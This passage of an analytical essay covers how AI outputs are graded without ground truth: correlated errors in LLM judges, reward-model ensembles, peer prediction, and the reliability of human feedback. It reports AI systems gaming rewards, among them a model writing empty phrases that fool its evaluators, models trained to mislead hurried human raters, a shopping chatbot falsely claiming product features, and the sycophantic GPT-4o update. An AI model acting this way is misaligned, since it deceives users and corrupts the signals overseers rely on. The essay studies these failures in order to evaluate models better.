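If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so a = 0.9. The same steps give b = 0.8 and c = 0.7, so we know each grader's accuracy without having looked up any answers.

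The square root could also be −0.8, which would give accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Graders with those accuracies would agree with one another exactly as often, so we also have to assume that these three are more accurate than chance. This assumption is usually reasonable, but not for questions about which there is a common misconception.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979, using the example of anaesthetists grading patients' fitness for surgery. It allows more than two classes and lets each grader make some mistakes more often than others. The calculation can start from a rough guess at the true classes, such as the majority vote. It estimates each grader's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to weight the verdicts and improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

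A year later Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two groups with different rates of disease. The method has six unknowns: the disease rate in each group, and each test's error rates on sick and on healthy people. The test results in each group supply three independent frequencies, which gives six equations. A developer could try this by running unit tests and a model judge on code from a strong assistant and a weak one. But the method assumes that each test's error rates are the same in both groups, and a strong assistant may be much better at writing bad code that the judge accepts.

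### Two judges against an expert

Both methods assume that the signals make mistakes independently, and the results can be badly wrong when they don't. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and two model judges are each right 70% of the time. The judges were trained on much the same data and agree with each other on 95% of answers. The expert's mistakes are independent of theirs, so each judge agrees with the expert on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of answers.

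| Grader | Formula for (2 × accuracy − 1)² | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Each judge | 0.32 × 0.90 / 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The formula overestimates the judges' accuracy because they tend to make the same mistakes. The expert disagrees with both judges on 31.5% of answers and is right in 79% of these cases, but the estimates imply that the expert is wrong in nearly all of them. A simple majority vote would be right on 72% of all answers, much less often than the expert alone.

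More answers of the same kind wouldn't help, because a very poor expert and two excellent, independent judges, with the accuracies in the third column, would produce every combination of verdicts just as often.

Adding a fourth grader helps a little. Suppose a second expert is right 80% of the time and makes independent mistakes. The experts agree with each other on 74% of answers, and the new expert agrees with each judge on 62%. No four independent graders could produce these rates, so we can tell that some of the graders share mistakes, but not which ones. It may be the judges, but we would expect exactly the same verdicts if the judges were independent and 97% accurate, while the experts were right only 67% and 63% of the time and tended to be wrong on the same answers.

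*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this for judges that give numerical scores. If h is any quantity that varies from answer to answer, such as a bonus for length, then adding h to the supposed true quality of each answer and subtracting it from every judge's supposed error leaves the scores unchanged. The scores would therefore be the same whether long answers really are better or every judge overrates them by the same amount. Telling these cases apart requires an outside anchor or some further assumption.

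### How often AI graders make the same mistakes

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much AI graders' mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But more accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

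This affects grading, because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favor models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, marked 71% of free-text answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions with an answer key, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges showed some preference for similar models, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independent grades.

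A standard formula from survey sampling estimates how much a panel of such judges is worth. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their average verdict varies as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges would be worth only 2.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the standard was the majority view of 100 human annotators. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. *SynthAVE*, a study of automatic labeling for online shops, measured the same thing for 21 combinations of model and prompt.

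| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026): models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge, at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method reached 70.7%, worse than the majority vote, although it gained 0.8 points on another dataset. Asking the judges to reason step by step made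 their mistakes more alike.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. If the human majority is wrong about an item, every judge that gets it right appears to make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like an error that all judges share. Such noise probably doesn't explain most of the result here. On items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, Kohli's nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of their own reference labels, the average correlation hardly changed.

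The last row of the table is the most worrying for developers who rely on the best models, because its three judges were right about 92% of the time but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker judges makes a panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone.

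So the formula doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. *SynthAVE* reports that its panel beat every individual judge, even though it was worth only 2.6 votes. A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a blind spot that only some judges had, by reversing the reference labels on answers where those judges already favored the other response. As the blind spot grew to 20% of the items, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07. This made the panel look more independent, but its majority verdicts became less reliable.

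### Ensembles of reward models

Shared mistakes matter even more during training, because training tends to exploit any error in the reward. A common defense is to score each response with an ensemble of several reward models and combine the results. A response that gets too high a score from one model may not get one from the others.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the models have to be. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. All 25 predicted held-out human choices about equally well, but they disagreed about the responses a language model gave after being trained for reward. Ensembles of reward models built from separately pretrained models resisted reward hacking better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and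 both did better than single reward models.

Averaging the scores of several reward models did not eliminate reward hacking. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble had the same weakness, so averaging did not remove it.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that if developers average n reward models drawn at random from a training process, the results approach those of training on the process's average reward model as n grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That average is the true reward if the process is unbiased, but otherwise a larger ensemble estimates the wrong reward more precisely.

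Suppose each reward model's error has a shared part with variance 1 and a private part with variance 4. One model's error then has a variance of 5. Averaging four models reduces it to 1 + 4/4 = 2, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 1.04, but it never falls below 1. Disagreement among the models reflects only the private part, so a developer who uses disagreement as a warning gets no warning when all the models make the same mistake.

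Picking the response with the highest average score out of K responses can still exploit the error that remains after averaging. Afrin and Shihab show that, under a common assumption about how rare large errors are, the expected overstatement of the chosen response's quality is at most √(2v log K), where v describes the size of the averaged error. With v = 1, the limit is about 2.1 for 10 responses and 3.7 for 1,000. In their trial on school mathematics problems, using five judges instead of one reduced this overstatement and raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the judges clearly chose better answers than a plain average.

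An ensemble can also fail completely under long training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on similar problems without giving it the answers. The reward for each solution rose with the probability that an evaluator assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" The model began as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with an answer key. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had started writing that "the only logical conclusion" was that its answer was correct.

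They then averaged the verdicts of four different evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way, because the model found empty phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

### Paying graders to agree

So far we have assumed that graders report what they think. If they gain by reporting something else, or don't examine what they are grading, their agreement means even less. Peer prediction methods are designed to reward honest reports without an answer key, by scoring each grader against another grader's reports. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the name in 2005.

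Rewarding graders simply for agreeing fails, because two graders who mark everything "right" always agree. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a remedy in 2013. In a simple version, a grader gains a point for matching a peer's verdict on the same answer, and loses a point if the grader's verdict on one answer matches the peer's verdict on an unrelated one. If graders A and B from the first example, with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, are both honest, they match on 74% of shared answers and 50% of unrelated ones, so their average score is 0.24. A's average falls to 0 if A guesses (0.50 − 0.50) or if both graders always say "right" (1 − 1).

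The method needs many comparable items, graders who can't coordinate, and peers who are mostly honest. It also needs graders to earn more by matching on the truth than on anything else, which is the independence problem again. The two model judges that agree on 95% of answers would earn 0.45 from each other, while the much more accurate expert would earn only 0.16 when paired with either of them. Graders can earn even more by ignoring quality. If half of the answers are longer than 200 words and both graders mark exactly those answers right, they always agree and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, about twice what A and B earn by judging honestly.

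People might never settle on such a rule without talking to one another. Language models are more likely to, because they already share many mistakes and training reinforces whatever earns reward. Rentschler and Roberts didn't use peer prediction, since their evaluators received no reward, but their model found phrases that persuaded several evaluators at once. A peer-prediction scheme for models would have to reward such shortcuts less than the truth, and checking that it does requires some answers already known to be true or false.

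### A standard with no privileged clock

Timekeeping shows that a good standard can be an average of many instruments, none of which is treated as the correct one. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time around the world, is a weighted average of about 450 atomic clocks in more than 80 timing centers. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) calculates it from clock comparisons the centers make every five days, according to its *Establishment of International Atomic Time and Coordinated Universal Time*. Each center keeps its own local version of UTC and learns only afterward how far that version was off.

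Until 2014, the weights favored clocks with a stable rate. Panfilo's *Improvements in the algorithms for UTC* explains that since January of that year they have favored clocks with a predictable rate. A clock that gains exactly 100 nanoseconds every day is therefore very good, because the calculation can correct for the gain. If the clocks are independent, the best weight is inversely proportional to the average squared prediction error, so a clock with twice the typical error gets a quarter of the weight. No clock may have more than four times the average weight, which for 450 clocks is a little under 1% of the total.

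A developer could weight reward models in a similar way, with a similar limitation. The clocks' records show how closely each clock keeps to the average, but not whether the average runs at the right speed. A report by the International Association of Geodesy describes a drift in the clock average relative to a separate set of instruments. BIPM dealt with the drift in August 2011 by changing how it predicts the clocks' behavior.

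Those separate instruments are the primary frequency standards, which are built to reproduce the second as it is defined. By international agreement, a second is 9,192,631,770 cycles of a particular radiation from caesium-133 atoms. Many of the ordinary clocks use caesium too, but a commercial one can be off by about 300 nanoseconds after a year, while the best primary standards would be off by about 3. Only about ten laboratories have instruments used in this way. BIPM uses them to measure how far the average's second is from the defined one and adjusts the average's rate accordingly. Slides from a colloquium of ITU-R (2003), the radio branch of the International Telecommunication Union, describe the accuracy of atomic time as "conferred" by these measurements.

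No single clock is the reference for UTC, but the second has a fixed definition. Averaging the clocks keeps time steady, and caesium measurements set the length of the second to match that definition.

The closest thing rewards have to a reference standard is a small set of cases in which the right verdict isn't in doubt. Rentschler and Roberts tried this by showing the evaluator the correct answer for some of the mathematics problems. Accuracy no longer collapsed when they did this for 10% of the problems, and it declined slightly when they did it for only 1%. Adding three evaluators had not prevented the collapse. The answers may have helped because the empty phrases were the same on every problem, so penalizing them on a few was enough. A model that could tell which problems had an answer attached might learn to behave well only on those.

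Mathematics is an easy case because answers with a key are the same kind of thing as answers without one. *DualEval* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) ranked 18 leading models by combining benchmarks that have answer keys with reward-model scores for open-ended requests. It then replaced the reward model with a weaker one. The old and new rankings correlated at between 0.84 and 0.99 in coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge, which had both kinds of data, but at only 0.25 for everyday requests, which had no answer keys.

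This agreement may not show that both rankings track what users want, because the answer keys went into both and would have pulled them together even if the keys had little to do with what users want. In specialist knowledge, the weaker reward model alone predicted 78% of the stronger one's clear preferences between open-ended answers, but only 61% once Li and colleagues combined it with the answer keys. The keys made the ranking steadier partly by moving it toward what benchmarks measure.

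Caesium doesn't have this problem because its atoms behave the same way everywhere and the definition of the second based on them applies to every second. An answer key covers only the questions it includes. For everyday advice, the obvious candidate for ground truth is the careful judgment of people who know the subject, but they often disagree.

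## Human judgment as the standard

The target is what people want from a system, so their own judgment seems closer to it than a test result or a reward model's score. This gives them a unique claim to the final word. The argument includes a claim about accuracy, that people usually know what they want, so their judgments are good evidence of the target. It also includes a claim about authority, that what people want is theirs to decide, so nobody may overrule them, even someone who could predict their satisfaction better than they can.

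### Authority and accuracy

A user who rates an AI system's answer both sets the standard and judges how well the answer meets it. These roles are separate in timekeeping, where an international agreement defines the second and clocks measure it more or less accurately. The right to decide doesn't depend on judging accurately. A surgeon may know better than a patient whether an operation will relieve the pain, but the patient decides whether to have it. Even if the patient refuses and later regrets it, the surgeon had no right to operate.

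In the invoice example, the owner's thumbs-up for Fix A expresses a wish that the export should work and a belief that it now does. The owner has authority over the wish, so if the owner decides that finishing tonight matters more than sending every invoice, an expert who disagrees can only advise. But nobody has authority over whether 212 invoices went out, so a developer who corrects the owner's mistaken belief about that isn't overruling the owner. Lang and Forré's method of adjusting feedback for false beliefs depends on this distinction between wishes and beliefs.

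The owner's authority also has limits, because customers who never receive an invoice have interests of their own. That authority doesn't pass to other people either. Much human feedback comes from paid annotators who compare answers to questions somebody else asked. An annotator doesn't have the owner's authority and can only guess what the person who asked would want, so the verdict needs to be accurate.

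Even users' ratings of their own conversations can mislead when developers apply them to other users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of a chatbot whose users write the prompts and rate the answers. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they get. A reward model can't learn from these ratings whether the experts liked the jargon because of the topic or because of their expertise. It may then reward the same jargon when a newly diagnosed patient asks about the same disease. To separate the two causes, developers need to record who gave each rating and have both experts and patients rate similar material.

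### Which judgment counts

If people have the final word, we still have to choose among their judgments.

| Judgment | Who usually gives it | What the person has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Click | User | A first impression of the answer |
| Quick comparison | Paid annotator | Two answers and a few minutes |
| Expert review | Specialist | A close reading of the work |
| Verdict in hindsight | User | What happened after acting on the answer |
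| Considered view | User | The facts, the alternatives and time to think |

The shop owner clicks thumbs-up on the day of the fix, then is furious six months later on learning that 212 invoices never went out. The owner had the authority to make both judgments, so authority is no reason to prefer one over the other. A better reason to prefer the later judgment is that the owner would prefer it too. An owner who wanted the invoices sent would take back the thumbs-up after learning that they weren't, but would be no less angry after remembering the thumbs-up.

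This suggests that the best standard is the view a person would hold after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. But developers almost never have a record of that view, because people don't reflect at length on each chatbot reply. Developers have to estimate it, and their estimate of what users would want after more thought can easily become what they think users ought to want. This gives developers more power as the standard moves further from what people actually say.

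### Ratings without a preference behind them

All five judgments also assume that the person has a view to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to argue that annotators often don't. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training on people's ratings.) In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

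Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but must respond. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a careless reading. A genuine preference reflects the person's real values or tastes, although these may still be unsettled.

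PRISM is a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases in the dataset, the same person gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores from one person | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
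| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask the question better and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Train on it, allowing for differences in values |

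The researchers examined only inconsistent ratings, so these proportions don't describe human feedback in general. They sorted the ratings by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They thought this implausible for greetings, so they classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude.

They propose four consistency checks for finding weak responses in other datasets. Developers can show an annotator the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of two answers, or compare the annotator's ratings of several items that involve the same value. Changes over time suggest a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. They estimate that the simplest check, repeating 5% of the items, would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. But no consistency check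 can detect that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, because each may apply their own meaning consistently.

One test of sensitivity to wording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. A single researcher chose three pairs of prompts that seemed equivalent and four pairs in which one prompt seemed clearly worse. In the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, 7.9% of the paired ratings put the prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

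The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is less informative. Of 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But the replies differed in about half of those 136 pairs, and different replies may deserve different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues' main result is about how annotator inconsistency affects harm labels. In the abstract, they report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Their analysis supports a smaller shift in ratings. The 13 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

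In simulated panels of five annotators, a realistic number for this kind of work, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. It isn't clear how these counts produce the figure of 18.6%. More consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, so if inconsistency is an error, it does not average out. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about survey biases, such as a tendency to agree or to pick the first option, which a larger sample does not reduce.

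Ghafouri and colleagues don't want to abandon human feedback. They accept that many comparisons are probably sound, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They also accept that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be worth training on. Their doubts are mostly about questions that involve values, such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support. They leave open whether filtering annotators would improve reward models.

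### What consistency proves

The survey researchers treat consistency as the mark of a real preference because, they argue, genuine preferences tend to last, stay the same when a question is reworded, fit with a person's other attitudes and predict what the person does. This resembles Regnault's argument for comparing thermometers. If someone has one settled view and the ratings record it accurately, two ratings of the same thing must agree.

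When an annotator gives the same response two different scores, something has gone wrong, but it may not be the annotator's preference. An annotator can be sure that "Hi there! How can I help you today?" is a fine reply to "Hello", and choose it over an insult every time, without knowing whether it deserves 50 or 100. The problem there is the scale, although that hardly explains a score of 10. People also change their minds for good reasons, such as learning something new. Consistent judgments prove even less than inconsistent ones, because someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

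Another problem with the filter in the harm study is that it measures consistency across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, rather than across repeated ratings of the same prompt. It compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across random selections of that annotator's ratings. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to all five privacy prompts, while another gives 20, 40, 60, 75 and 90 because each prompt asks for more sensitive details than the last. If their ratings are equally spread out overall, the first annotator counts as more consistent, though the second may have read the prompts more carefully. Annotators who condemn whole themes would look both strict and consistent, which could explain part of the link between strictness and consistency.

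Filtering annotators also changes whose judgments set the standard. Those removed are more permissive on average, so the standard becomes stricter. Excluding them may be right if they weren't paying attention. But if the aim is to learn what the public regards as harmful, their views count as much as anyone's, and the spread of their ratings isn't a good enough reason to exclude them.

### Approval without correctness

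A person with a clear aim can still be misled by the answer they are judging. The best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes three rewards: what developers truly want, what people with limited time approve of, and the automatic score used in training as a stand-in for that approval.

Wen and colleagues trained language models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it with two different reward models, one built from general chatbot preferences and one from people's judgments of similar arguments. In the second task, the model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study showed that people mostly check programs with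 a few simple tests.

They then paid people to judge the results, with a bonus for being right. Readers had three minutes per answer, and programmers had ten.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
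| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When Wen and colleagues trained models on human judgments, correctness hardly improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for their answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests that the programmers evaluating them wrote. These programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain why they were misled. When the researchers trained on correctness itself, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

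The ground truth also came from people. For the reading task, the right answer was the one chosen by a group of three to five people with no time limit. For the programming task, a correct solution had to pass every test in a set that people had written without time pressure, with an average of 34 tests per set. The experiment therefore measures hurried human judgment against unhurried human judgment. That is reasonable here because both groups were trying to answer the same factual question and one had more time.

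Later work has cast doubt on how much the experiment shows about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether it was right. The language model, given only the shortened passages, could seldom work out the right answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, their trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

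Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup for the general reward model by giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. They blame the missing text for the original hacking, but their results don't quite support this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the hacking didn't return. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the hacking must also have depended on something else they changed.

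Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since people often judge answers without checking the source, but their paper hadn't mentioned that the information was missing. Chandna and colleagues found that roughly a third of the programming prompts had been cut short too, though they didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. So the approval figures still describe how real people judged those particular models. It is much less certain that training with properly informed reward models would produce similar models.

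Chandna and colleagues say the general danger has already occurred in commercial systems trained on users' feedback, but they think feedback from annotators is importantly different. One likely reason is that an annotator can have instructions, training and time to check an answer, while a user clicks on whatever pleases them.

### Feedback in hindsight

If people misjudge an answer because they don't yet know how it will turn out, we could ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot that can see each product's features when the customer can't. Suppose, for example, that a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. If the customer rates the chat as soon as it ends, the rating depends on what they expect, and the chatbot can raise their expectations by falsely claiming that a television has 8K.

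In their method, the customer makes a choice, a separate model simulates what happens next, and the rater sees that outcome before giving feedback. The simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, so a false claim about a television can't improve the simulated outcome. The simulation may contain errors, but adding to them wouldn't earn the chatbot better feedback.

To check the method, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in the two ways. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs, and buyers could then keep the item or return it. The researchers also gave each choice a "true utility" of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable item. For a suitable item, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable item was available for $400 scored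 0.8.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The later rating agrees with the utility formula, which is easy to accept here because a customer who asks for 8K presumably wants it. However, the training feedback came entirely from a large language model, which played the customer and the judge and simulated the outcomes. The human study is therefore more direct evidence for the resulting chatbot than for collecting hindsight feedback from real users.

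Hindsight also has gaps. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, so a customer whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable television would have had no reason to complain. The theory behind the method also treats the customer's preferences as fixed. That is reasonable for televisions but not for a chatbot that gradually persuades someone that their family is plotting against them, because that person might be very grateful for the warning when asked a year later.

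### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between kinds of human judgment when deciding whether to release the flattering update to GPT-4o. In a short explanation published on April 29, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It described the signals involved in a longer explanation on May 2.

Besides the new reward based on users' clicks, the update included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", though it calls this an early assessment and doesn't describe the signal. Neither account reports a test of removing only the click-based reward.

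The update had done well in the automated evaluations and in the user trial, which also tracked side-by-side preferences and usage. Only some of the expert testers had objected, and their objections were vague. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI sided with the users and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night before withdrawing the update.

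The company has since said that it builds its models for users but that it is "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It accepts the users' authority but treats their clicks as evidence that can be wrong. It had set aside the expert testers' unease partly because it was hard to measure. But those testers knew the Model Spec well and had used the model extensively, and impressions like theirs can be more accurate than a precise count of clicks.

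OpenAI proposed different remedies in its two explanations. In the first, it planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, a form of hindsight. In the second, it promised to block a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback, and said that hands-on testing should count for more.

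Both remedies would probably have stopped this update, but they could conflict over another. Users might stay happy for months with an assistant that experts consider manipulative. The promise to block releases suggests that the experts would then overrule the users. That would be easy to defend if the experts had noticed a harm users couldn't see, but much harder if they simply disliked the assistant's manner.

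### Norms instead of preferences

All these remedies are ways to measure people's preferences more accurately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong standard for a general-purpose assistant, however well we measure them. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and revise their preferences when those values and reasons change. Some preferences are also unacceptable, and a theory of how to satisfy preferences doesn't explain which ones should be satisfied.

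They add that annotators often aren't reporting their own preferences. An annotator who rates how well a response follows instructions is judging it as an example of its kind, just as a person can judge a knife to be sharp without wanting one. These judgments are a reasonable guide within one task but a poor guide to what is good for a person overall. An assistant that tries to maximize its reward across many tasks also has a reason to steer its user toward requests that are easy to satisfy.

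Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still let systems learn a reward for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can usually say how much comfort is worth how much time. For anything broader, they want AI systems to follow norms suited to their social role. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, and everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on what that involves.

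By this standard, the GPT-4o update was bad even if users enjoyed it, because good assistants don't encourage impulsive decisions. We can judge that without waiting to see whether users regret it. Likewise, a competent programmer doesn't silently drop a customer's invoices, whichever button the shop owner presses.

One reply is that if the people affected must agree on the norms, human judgment is still the standard, but it applies to general rules instead of individual answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people often contest such norms and that we have to decide whose judgments count. They also accept, in a footnote, that even formal theories of moral reasoning must ultimately be checked against human judgments.

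Moving to rules has advantages, since people can spend longer on a rule than on one of a million comparisons, and they can settle it before they see a flattering answer. Rodemann and colleagues, who also prefer stated principles to observed behavior, think people are reasonably good at setting rational rules but rather bad at following them. But somebody still has to decide whether a given answer follows the rule, and a hurried annotator can get that wrong too.

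Norms also leave many decisions to the user. A good assistant would tell the shop owner that one invoice has no postcode and ask whether to send the others tonight or hold the whole batch until someone finds the address. The answer depends on what the owner wants, so no description of the assistant's role contains it.

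## Tests, answer keys and written principles as the standard

Most problems with human ratings arise because a person has to judge each answer after a model writes it, and that person may be hurried, flattered or misinformed. Developers can avoid this by having a program check the outcome, or by writing down what makes an answer good before anyone sees one. Both methods still rely on human judgment at an earlier stage, when someone writes the test or the principle, and that judgment can also be wrong.

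### Rewards from the environment

Researchers call training on checkable outcomes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain what usually happens once the verifier has marked each response in a group 1 or 0. The training program calculates an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group).

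Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight solutions pass, and a pass earns 1 and a fail 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. Nobody has to rate the solutions, so the model can practice on as many problems as there are answer keys or tests.

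Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that rewards from the environment can take AI further than human ratings can. They object that experts rate a treatment plan or an experiment before anybody has tried it, so an agent trained on those ratings can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. They would instead use grounded rewards, which are based on measurements taken after the agent acts, such as a user's resting heart rate, an exam result or the strength of a new material. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

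The point about a ceiling is convincing, but a signal from the environment may not reflect what people want. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes profit, likes and visits. Even heart rate is a proxy, since a drug can lower it without making anyone fitter. They accept that no single signal is enough, and sketch a system in which a neural network combines signals to suit the user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. In their description, user feedback is the top-level goal and the grounded signals serve it, so human judgment still takes priority.

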